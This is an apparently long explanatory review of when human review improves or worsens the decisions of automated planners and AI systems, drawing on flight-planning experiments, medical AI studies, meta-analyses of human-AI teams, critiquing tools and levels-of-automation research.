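With the earlier values of *c* and *k*, the threshold rises from about 92% to about 99% when *R* is 10 and to about 99.9% when *R* is 100. Reviewing a very good planner's choices can therefore be worthwhile even though it reduces the number of good plans, provided the failures it prevents are bad enough.

The argument depends on which errors the reviewer makes. *R* is large only if the plans the reviewer spoils end up mildly bad, such as a detour that wastes fuel. A reviewer who changes a safe route into one between two severe storms does as much damage as one who approves such a route. The reviewer must also be good at catching the serious errors in particular, which even experts sometimes are not.

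*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* gives an example from medicine. Intussusception is a bowel obstruction in children that needs urgent treatment. The AI model alone detected 81.7% of cases on X-rays and cleared 81.7% of the children without the condition. Three radiologists who used the model detected only 47.6% of cases but cleared 93% of the children without the condition.

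Among 1,000 children, 100 of whom have the condition, the model alone would miss 18 and raise 165 false alarms, for 183 errors in all. The radiologists would miss 52 and raise 63 false alarms, for a lower total of 115. But if one missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, the model's errors are equivalent to 345 false alarms and the radiologists' to 583. Human judgement here reduced the less serious errors and added more serious ones, the reverse of what people hope for when they defend review as protection against rare disasters.

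In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study that followed patients at several hospitals, radiologists found 98.9% of brain haemorrhages, compared with 95.9% for the AI. They raised false alarms on 0.17% of the scans without bleeding, compared with 12.65% for the AI. They diagnosed all 45 haemorrhages that the AI missed, and the AI detected all 12 that they missed. Because the radiologists made fewer errors of both kinds, their review improves on the AI's own reading whether missed haemorrhages or false alarms do more harm.

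### What the pooled experiments found

The largest studies of how people and AI generally perform together are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a pilot does with a suggested route.

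To compare experiments that used different scores, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

The people with AI scored 0.64 higher than the people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (interval −0.39 to −0.07). An employer can use the first comparison to decide whether to give its staff an AI tool, but not whether a person should review an AI system that could do the job unaided, because people may improve a great deal with the system's help and still do worse than it does alone. Many studies report only the first comparison. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted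 radiology assessment of cancer*, for example, pools 23 studies in which clinicians detected 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it, which doesn't show how many the AI would have detected without them.

The second comparison is closer to the review condition, and the two are identical in experiments where the AI was better alone. In those experiments, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI, so people on average made the AI's choices worse. Where the person was better alone, the combination scored 0.46 above the person, and therefore above the AI too.

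Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task also know better when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI at identifying birds.

Because *a* was 0.73 both times, the difference must come from *c* and *k*. With the hotel reviews, people spoiled four more answers than they fixed in every 100. With the birds, they fixed 17 more than they spoiled, so they fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Whether an AI needs a reviewer therefore depends as much on the reviewer's skill at that task as on the AI's accuracy.

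The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above, though that estimate came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Neither average applies directly to pilots, because en-route planning involves both kinds of task. Accepting or rejecting a finished route is a choice between options, while drawing one is closer to creation. The results also varied too much between experiments to predict from an average how a particular planner and its reviewers would do.

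### Newer systems, similar results

The pooled loss might have reflected older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments they pooled also predate the spread of generative AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they cover 420 papers with 1,955 results, almost none of which appeared in the earlier work. The table compares the two analyses.

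| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The loss relative to the better of the two, the person or the AI alone, did not shrink with newer systems. Its exact size is uncertain, because leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces it from 0.35 to 0.20. Fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over the person alone, so that benefit may be somewhat inflated. The comparison with the better of the two showed no clear sign of the same problem.

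AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and a second AI agent, built on a different company's model, found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. The researchers call their own checks a sanity test and want larger independent ones. They also excluded rule-based decision aids and simple predictive models, so the analysis provides little direct evidence about a route planner like the one Layton and his co-authors built.

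A smaller review by a different group is compatible with these results but adds little evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten studies of clinicians working with language models. The clinicians' scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions rose by about five percentage points on average, but that average comes from only two studies. Wang and colleagues would expect the next study to find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always beat it.

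### Were the experiments a fair test?

A reasonable objection to these experiments is that they gave people little chance to review well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

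People and AI together did somewhat better when people received feedback. The combination scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone with feedback and 0.17 below it without, although neither figure differed clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, because only then can they learn which explanations to believe.

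This weakens any claim that people are bound to make a good AI system worse, but it doesn't yet show that feedback would fix the problem. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The interval for the gain with both feedback and explanations also includes zero. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can settle the matter. Some real reviewers also work under conditions much like those in the laboratory. A dispatcher who rejects a route may see later whether the storms merged, but can't compare the outcomes because nobody flies the rejected route.

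The other half of the objection is that the participants were not experts. Many were students or people recruited online for small payments. In the 2024 analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants, but that result concerns improvement over the person working alone.

The evidence from studies of experts is also mixed. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, reports an experiment in which radiologists made systematic mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own judgement. Unless someone can correct those mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Individual experts also differ, so an average over all reviewers would hide the ones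 worth keeping. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had.

A planner that does well on average may still do badly on some cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) explored this with a fact-checking task. The plan for its second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 people to assess claims with different amounts of information from an AI. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide cases where it was confident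 and sent uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's prediction.

The review condition shows why reviewing only the hard cases can work. Suppose a planner is right in 98% of 800 easy cases and 70% of 200 hard ones, which gives 924 good plans. If the reviewer from the earlier example checked all 1,000, the total would barely change, to about 923, but checking only the hard cases would raise it to 953. This policy depends on knowing which cases are hard. A planner that treats its forecasts as certain has no basis for marking a gap between two storms as doubtful, so the poor eastern route in Case 3 could have gone through without review.

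## Which designs help people catch a planner's mistakes?

When a planner can't flag its own doubtful routes, the reviewer has to find them. Designers have tried to make this easier by changing what the screen shows, whether the user or the planner proposes a solution first, when advice appears, and how much of the planner's reasoning the user can see and adjust. Users liked most of these changes, but few experiments tested whether they helped people catch more mistakes.

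### More than one route on the screen

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer should find the best route in each general direction, for example north and south of a storm, and leave the choice to the pilot. They hoped that having to choose would make pilots look closely at the weather and ask which route would be better if the forecast was wrong, as many sketchers had done in Case 1. They called this speculation and did not test it.

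In Case 3, a pilot with the automatic design would have started with two suggested detours, one to the east and one to the west. The software would have had to relax its limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation to find the western route, so the screen would have needed a label showing that the two routes met different limits. That label might have made matters worse by making the eastern route look smoother and drier.

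Having the planner suggest a second route may not be enough for pilots to catch its mistake, because at least three of the four pilots who accepted the poor route, including A9, had already explored another direction. A second suggestion would have saved them the work of drawing a route, but they could still have compared the two badly.

The software must also decide which route represents each direction. In Case 3, a pilot could fly east through the gap between the storms or take a long detour east around all of them. A search for the shortest route would pick the gap, so the software would show the most dangerous eastern route as the best one.

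Layton and colleagues also suggested letting pilots remove bad options from the map. The pilot would set a limit, such as light turbulence, and the computer would hide or dim every stretch of jet route that exceeded it. The pilot would still draw the route but would have fewer legs to consider. This might have helped the two sketchers who needed six attempts each in Case 3.

The routes left on the map would have depended on the limits the pilot set. If he allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the western route that the computer found would have stayed. If he allowed neither, part of that route would have disappeared, but the path between the two severe storms would have remained. A pilot could easily assume that any leg still on the map was safe.

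Dimming might have helped S6, the sketcher who misread the forecast map and turned east to avoid storms that had not yet reached the area south of Pueblo. If the software had checked each leg against the weather expected at the time the aircraft would reach it, the legs south of Pueblo might have stayed visible. For this kind of mistake, Layton and colleagues also recommended making it far more obvious whether a map shows current or forecast weather, and animating the weather over the whole flight.

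They also cautioned that pilots given any list of suggested routes may fixate on it and fail to notice that a better route is missing or that a listed one is poor.

### A warning near the storm

Layton and colleagues also proposed that the software warn the pilot when a route might be too close to a developing problem, or not suggest such a route at all. In Case 3, a warning would have appeared where the eastern route passed between the two severe storms. A warning could also have helped S6, because software can check a hand-drawn route as easily as one of its own.

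To give this warning, the software needs what the planner lacked, an estimate of how wrong the forecast might be. Suppose the forecast speed of each storm could be off by *e* miles per hour, and the aircraft will reach the gap in *t* hours. Each storm could then be *et* miles closer to the other than forecast, so a simple rule would warn the pilot if

width of the gap < 2*et*.

With a possible error of 10 miles per hour, the rule would trigger a warning for any gap narrower than 30 miles at 90 minutes before arrival, but only for gaps narrower than about seven miles at 20 minutes. The rule allows for storms that move unexpectedly but not for storms that grow, and growth was part of the danger in Case 3. If the designer overlooked growth, the warning system would be brittle, like the planner it was meant to check.

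A more cautious rule would catch more dangerous routes but also give more false alarms. In Case 1, the computer's route also ran close to a storm, but Layton and colleagues considered it reasonable. Suppose one route in 100 is dangerous, and the software warns about 90% of the dangerous routes and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 routes, it would give nine correct warnings and 99 false ones. Pilots would learn that 11 out of 12 warnings are false, and might dismiss a correct one.

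Withholding the route would prevent the pilot from ignoring a warning about it, but he also could not overrule a false alarm about a route he never saw. In Case 1, he might have missed the most fuel-efficient route without knowing it existed.

### Letting the person propose first

In critiquing, the person proposes all or part of a solution and the computer then comments on it, reversing the usual order. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, notes that such a program, called a critic, can work with limited knowledge, which makes it suitable for problems too open-ended to describe completely. For example, a critic might flag a route that passes too close to a storm even if it cannot find a better one.

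Philip Smith's group at Ohio State University tested critiquing in blood laboratories. Some patients have antibodies that would attack the red cells of certain donors, so medical technologists must identify these antibodies before a transfusion. They test the patient's blood against sample cells and rule out possibilities one by one. Like a flight planner, a technologist can rule out the right answer too early.

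*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used a computer critic with others who had no computer support. Across four cases, those with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). If the critic had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 200,000 experiments.

Any program that contains expert knowledge might be better than no support at all, so it is more useful to compare two kinds of support. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) describes a study in which 32 certified technologists worked with a computer in one of two roles. In one, it completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked, much as the constraints design searched for a route on request. In the other,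 it monitored the technologist's own analysis and criticised it along the way. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer did parts of the analysis for them than when it criticised their work.

This was a preliminary study, and the percentage alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. An increase of 29% could mean about 13 errors instead of 10, or 129 instead of 100, and chance could easily produce the smaller difference. Neither antibody study tested the computer working alone, so while both support critiquing as a way to help technologists, they can't show that a technologist with a critic does better than the program alone.

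A critic can fail in Case 3 for the same reason as the planner. A critic that treated the forecast as certain would have flagged the turbulence on A9's western route and flagged nothing on the eastern one. S6 would have drawn his route between the storms and received no criticism, which he could have taken as approval. The critic needs information the planner lacks, such as a rule about gaps that might close. Its only advantage over the planner is that a designer can add such a rule without working out how to weigh it against fuel, time and comfort.

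### Holding the advice back

Designers can also keep the planner as it is and delay its advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people saw a recommendation only after making a first decision or after a delay. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they push people to think before they see an answer. The measures reduced overreliance, but people disliked them. Zhang and colleagues also note that most studies of AI recommendations used simple, artificial tasks and non-expert participants, so the results may not carry over to pilots.

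Delaying the computer's recommendation until people have sketched their own route helps them see where they disagree with it. In Case 3, nine of the ten sketchers chose something other than the eastern route. If the computer had then shown them that route, all nine would have seen that their plan differed from the planner's and had a reason to compare the two. The tenth, S6, had drawn the same kind of route, so the recommendation would have made him more confident in a bad plan.

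Delaying the advice lets people form their own view first, but they can still abandon a right answer when the advice arrives, as the pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment sometimes did.

Delaying the computer's help also means people go without it when they may need it most. In Case 2, a planner that waited for the pilot's own route could still have corrected the four sketchers who went south, but only if they had time to plan twice and were willing to change their minds.

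A newer approach is to vary the help from one moment to the next. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes an AI model that learns from continuous feedback how much help to give each person. Its researchers tested the model online with more than 1,000 people. Such a system would get little feedback from pilots' diversion decisions because diversions are rare. The 32 pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had made a median of only 1.5 diversions in their careers.

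### Support from the start of a diversion

Zhang and colleagues wanted to help pilots think for themselves without leaving them unaided. They studied diversions, in which a crew must choose another airport. A bad choice can be disastrous. Zhang (2023) describes a diversion in which the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway at Vienna.

Their tool ran on a tablet beside a flight simulator. It showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather and runway conditions at each, the time needed to get there and the fuel that would remain. Thirty-two professional pilots tested it, eight with each of four versions:

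- the table alone, which appeared only in an emergency;
- the table with recommendations, in which the tool ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three of them;
- continuous support, in which pilots could use the table throughout the flight, with yellow and red highlights for possible problems such as a wet runway, but no recommended airport;
- a combination of continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

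Each pilot flew three flights with an emergency. On the last, a power cut closed the destination, Hamburg, about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other Hamburg-bound aircraft that would also go there. In the real event behind this scenario, Hanover had filled up. Before the flights, the researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the information shown in the table. If a pilot considered asking about traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was already running out of room.

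| Version | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table alone | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than those with the table alone. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same counts gives 0.04. This is stronger evidence than Case 3 that a ready-made suggestion can lead pilots to a poor choice, but the result would narrowly miss significance after a correction for the three comparisons the researchers made. Most of the pilots who saw a recommendation chose Hanover even though they knew in general terms that the tool had limits.

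The evidence that continuous support reduces the harm is weaker. Three of the eight pilots with the combined version chose Hanover, compared with six of the eight with recommendations alone. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 31% of the time. The combined version may well be safer, but the groups were too small to show it.

The last column of the table measures more directly whether pilots caught the mistake. Seven pilots with the table alone avoided Hanover, but only five did so because of the traffic. The other two preferred Berlin because it was closer and did not mention the traffic. By this measure, five pilots caught the mistake with the table alone and two with recommendations, which is not a significant difference. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that recommendations make pilots more likely to choose an airport than that they stop pilots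 from noticing its problems.

Continuous support also misled some pilots, even though it made no recommendations. The runways at Berlin were slightly wet, which the pilots considered harmless, but the tool highlighted this in red. Pilots who saw only the plain table mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many who saw the highlights found the red hard to ignore, and one looked at Hanover because of it. Highlights mark the facts that count against an airport, so several together can work much like a ranking.

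Continuous support seemed to help most when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Many pilots who had been using the table during the flight had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing. Those with the combined version decided on average 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the p-value was 0.07. In the Hamburg scenario, most of this preparation was useless, because pilots had planned where to land urgently and now had plenty of time. After an engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had flown further, so they had to reassess their situation.

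Experts can also misjudge what pilots will find acceptable. Four pilots who helped design the scenarios said they would avoid Casablanca in the medical emergency and stay within Europe. The researchers therefore expected pilots to resist the recommendation of Casablanca, but 31 of the 32 chose it, including seven of the eight who had only the table. If the researchers had counted Casablanca as a mistake, they would have recorded a lot of overreliance when there was almost none.

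### Reasons and adjustable weights

NASA tried to make a diversion planner's recommendations easier to question. It developed the planner during research into flying airliners with one pilot, helped by an operator on the ground. The software ranks airports by scoring them on factors such as weather, fuel, distance and facilities. In an early test with 35 airline pilots (Dao, 2015), the pilots did not consider the software very transparent and did not always trust its first recommendation. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues report in *Human-Automation Teaming* that a user of a later version couldn't always tell whether it was prioritising weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement.

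NASA then added a table of the factors behind each recommendation, with sliders that let the operator change the weight of each one. The operator starts by choosing a "play", a preset plan for a type of event, which sets the initial weights and lists which tasks belong to the person and which to the computer. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a medical emergency. The planner ranks Cheyenne first because a trauma centre is three nautical miles from the airport. Denver's airport is closer to the aircraft but farther from its trauma centre. An operator who thinks landing quickly matters more can raise the weight on time and run the search again.

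Pilots had found the planner's numerical scores misleading, so the designers replaced them with descriptions in words, according to slides on the same study by Brandt, Russell and colleagues. An operator can check and judge a description such as "three nautical miles from the airport" but not a score of 0.8 for medical facilities.

In an invented example, airport A scores 9 for medical care and 6 for time, while airport B scores 5 and 9. If an operator uses the sliders to give medical care a weight of 2 and time a weight of 1, A ranks first by 24 to 19. With the weights reversed, B ranks first by 23 to 21. Seeing the ranking change shows the operator that the choice depends on how much time matters compared with better medical care.

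But the sliders cover only the factors in the planner's formula, so people can't use them to give weight to a factor the formula leaves out. The pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations, but none of the criteria covered traffic at Hanover. Such tools can help people correct a planner's wrong priorities, but they do less to help people notice a missing factor, unless seeing the list prompts someone to ask what else should be on it.

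Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested the new features with four dispatchers and two pilots. Each participant worked two 50-minute sessions, monitoring up to 30 simulated aircraft and arranging about six diversions per session. The planner ranked airports in both sessions, but participants had the sliders, the table of factors and the electronic checklists in only one.

All six participants preferred the version with the new features. They were also more confident that their diversions were appropriate, rating their confidence 7.8 out of 9 on average with the features and 6.3 without them (p = 0.01). They rated the planner's recommendations as somewhat more acceptable, but that difference was not significant. The ratings don't show whether the diversions were any better. Greater confidence is useful when the choice is right, but it could make a person less likely to reconsider a bad recommendation.

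*Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2017) found that operators had a lower workload with the features but took longer to send changed flight plans to the aircraft. They may have spent the extra time operating the additional controls or checking the planner's reasons. Checking would be worthwhile if it led them to reject bad recommendations, but in an urgent diversion the delay would be a disadvantage either way.

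NASA later moved the features to the cockpit, where 12 airline pilots flew three short scenarios with them and three without. Battiste and colleagues report that these pilots also preferred having the features, but their ratings of workload, trust and awareness of the situation did not differ between the two conditions. Battiste and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that the features produce more trust "when appropriate, and less when not". To show this, they would have needed to compare the pilots' trust in good recommendations with their trust in bad ones.

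### What users liked and what improved their decisions

Pilots' opinions are useful for deciding what information to provide. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they normally had to collect from several places. Even the plain table provided this overview. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. An earlier study, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found that pilots seemed to prefer unobtrusive support to an AI that ranked airports at the moment of decision.

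People's opinions of a design are less reliable than their decisions for judging whether it helps them catch mistakes. All the pilots accepted the highlights, and one said they felt "less patronizing" than recommendations, yet the highlights made some pilots less willing to consider Berlin. People disliked having to wait for advice, but waiting made them less likely to follow bad advice. The best evidence that a design reduces errors is for the critic in the antibody studies, and it comes from the technologists' diagnoses.

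One pilot suggested a form of delay that crews already practise. He said captains who name an airport first usually get agreement, so they should ask the first officer before giving their own opinion: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy." Pilots may accept a delay more readily when it follows a habit they already value, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Counting how often people accept bad advice is better than asking whether they like a tool, but the count can miss how the advice affected them. *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a 2025 critique of studies of medical AI, argues that people may follow part of a recommendation or take an idea from it without accepting the whole, so a simple record of acceptance or rejection would be incomplete. In the Hamburg scenario, such a record would also have counted three pilots as successes for avoiding Hanover, although its traffic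 was not among their reasons. Zhang and colleagues had to record the reasons for each choice to tell these pilots apart from those who had noticed the problem.

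## How should planning work be divided between people and automation?

Most of these remedies still have the computer find routes and the person judge them. Function allocation is the earlier decision about which parts of a task to give to people and which to automation. The flight-planning results suggest that the best split depends on how often situations arise that the computer can't handle, and on how serious the consequences of a poor plan are.

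### Giving each part to whoever does it better

The best-known method comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. He and his colleagues listed what people did better than machines, such as recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. They also listed what machines did better, such as fast calculation, repetitive work and doing many things at once. A designer who follows Fitts's list gives each function to whichever side does it better.

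In en-route planning, the computer would search for routes and calculate fuel and times. The pilot would decide how far to trust the forecast and how much fuel to use for extra safety. The constraints and automatic designs divide the work roughly this way. Case 2 shows the benefit, because most of the pilots who chose a route into the headwind were using the sketching design.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) similarly recommends automating where this makes up for people's weaknesses and lets them use their strengths. One weakness it lists for air traffic controllers is predicting how aircraft will move, which is a reason to let a computer do it. Another is noticing rare, unexpected events. But a pilot who reviews the routes of a usually reliable planner is looking for such events. A designer who has a computer search for routes because it does this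 better than people may therefore leave the pilot with a job that people do badly.

### How automating one part changes the rest

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), object that turning a person into a supervisor often changes the demands of the job without reducing them, and replaces some kinds of error with new ones. If they are right, a designer can't hand one function to a computer and expect the person to do the others as before.

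Fitts's method works only if the functions are largely independent. It assumes that if each person does their own part well, the combined result will be good, as Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999) describe in their study of US air traffic management, *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*. They add that few systems divide so cleanly.

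In Case 1, automating the search for a route also changed how pilots evaluated it, although searching and evaluating look like separate functions. Every pilot was responsible for judging the route. Many of those who sketched their own seem to have begun doubting the forecast while choosing a leg near the storm, a step that pilots given a finished route could skip.

A designer cannot tell from the objection whether the change will do harm. In Case 2, pilots who had the computer's help chose better routes, and in Case 4 the design made no clear difference. Dekker and Woods offer no list to replace Fitts's, so a designer still has to try each division of work on realistic cases. Their argument is not entirely independent of the pilot experiment, because the experiment came from Layton's dissertation and Woods served on the dissertation committee.

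### Stages and levels of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more detailed way to describe a division of work. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For example, a medical system might diagnose a patient automatically but leave the treatment to a doctor.

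Sheridan had earlier helped develop a ten-level scale for decisions, which the National Research Council reproduces. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one alternative, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. The table applies these definitions to the three versions of the test bed.

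| Stage | Sketching design | Constraints design | Automatic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Computer supplies weather data; pilot picks what to view | Same | Same |
| Analysing information | Computer calculates fuel, times and future positions | Same | Same, and computer detects a problem with the original route |
| Selecting a route | Level 1: pilot draws it | Level 4: computer suggests one when asked | Level 4: computer suggests one unasked |
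| Carrying it out | Not part of the experiment | Not part of the experiment | Not part of the experiment |

Even the sketching design automated part of the decision, because the computer recommended altitudes for the route the pilot had drawn.

The constraints and automatic designs get the same level for selecting a route because each suggests one route at a time. The scale doesn't account for when a suggestion appears, so a designer who relied on the level alone would miss this difference between the designs. Smith and colleagues (1997) thought the timing could shape how a person understands the problem.

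The stages also help locate the fault in Case 3. The pilots who accepted the poor eastern route made a bad decision, but the planner's error came earlier, when it analysed the forecast without any measure of uncertainty. The National Research Council lists confidence estimates among the features of highly automated information systems, but none of the three designs had them.

The Council advises designers to keep decisions with uncertain and risky consequences at lower levels of automation. For example, it considers handing an aircraft over to the next controller safe to automate. Sending an instruction to a pilot is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. By this rule, planning a route between two changeable storms should be less automated than planning a detour around a single solid line of storms, although the same software can do both.

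### Does more automation make failures worse?

More automation may improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, and Johnson (2025) still cites their analysis as evidence of the trade-off. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Both a higher level of automation and automation of a later stage counted as more automation.

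Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau, a correlation, to compare the two rankings. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
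| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments that compared automating only the analysis of information with also automating the choice of action. The correlation with performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Few of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure appears to rest on only two.

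The pilot experiment was not among the 18, but its results are consistent with theirs. With each increase in automation, fewer pilots chose the inefficient route in Case 2 and more chose the poor route in Case 3.

In most of the experiments behind the −0.34, the automation stopped working and people had to take over, so they knew that something had gone wrong. In Case 3, however, the flight planner kept giving advice, and pilots had to notice that the advice was bad. The −0.29 is closer to Case 3 because Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, but it also includes results from questionnaires and other tests of awareness.

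The correlations show how consistently results changed as automation increased, but not how much they changed. Onnasch and colleagues also recorded statistically insignificant differences as ties, which could hide real effects in small experiments.

Other researchers doubt that such findings can guide the design of a real workplace. David Kaber, whose experiments are among the 18, was concerned that individual studies had conflicting results. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber, argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from experimental data. They would rather build design principles from observations of complex work. Their doubts have some merit, since only three of the 18 experiments tested experts in realistic simulations.

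Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens helped create the model and was one of Onnasch's co-authors. The meta-analysis gives designers good reason to test how people cope when a planner fails, but they can't use it to predict how large the effect will be in a particular cockpit.

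### Comparing the cost of two designs

The pilot results allow a rough estimate of when each design is better. The estimate needs three quantities:

- *q* is the share of flights on which the planner meets a brittle case and suggests a poor plan;
- *L* is the cost of carrying out a poor plan;
- *e* is the cost of carrying out an inefficient one.

In Case 3, 10% of the sketchers and 40% of the pilots with the automatic design chose the poor route. In Case 2, 40% of the sketchers and none of the pilots with the automatic design chose an inefficient one. If Case 3 stands for all brittle cases and Case 2 for all other flights, the average cost per flight is

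sketching design: 0.1*qL* + 0.4(1 − *q*)*e*

automatic design: 0.4*qL*

The sketching design is therefore better when

0.3*qL* > 0.4(1 − *q*)*e*.

The left side is the benefit of accepting fewer poor plans, and the right side is the harm from the extra inefficient ones. If a poor plan is 100 times as bad as an inefficient one, sketching is better when more than about 1.3% of flights are brittle cases. If a poor plan is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 12%.

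The inefficient routes in Case 2 took about eight minutes longer. Ten times that is 80 minutes, roughly what an aircraft might lose by reaching a closed gap and turning back. A hundred times that is more than 13 hours. No detour would take that long, but avoiding a small chance of an accident could easily justify such a delay.

The constraints design falls between the other two: 30% chose the poor route in Case 3, and 10% chose the inefficient one in Case 2. The same calculation shows when each of the three designs would cost least.

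| Cost of a poor plan | Automatic design costs least | Constraints design costs least | Sketching design costs least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times an inefficient one | Below 9% brittle cases | 9% to 13% | Above 13% |
| 100 times an inefficient one | Below 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.5% | Above 1.5% |

A compromise between the two extremes is the best choice only within a narrow range. This result may be due to the small sample, because one pilot choosing differently would move the boundaries of that range.

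Each rate in these calculations comes from a single case, with ten pilots per design. If the designs made no real difference in Case 3, which is consistent with the data, the automatic design would always cost less. The 40-percentage-point difference in Case 2 could be anywhere from about 4 to 69 points.

Case 2 may also not be typical of ordinary flights, because Layton and colleagues designed it to make the less efficient direction look attractive. If only a third of ordinary flights were like that, and the designs made no difference to cost on the rest, the threshold with the higher cost would fall from 1.3% to about 0.4%.

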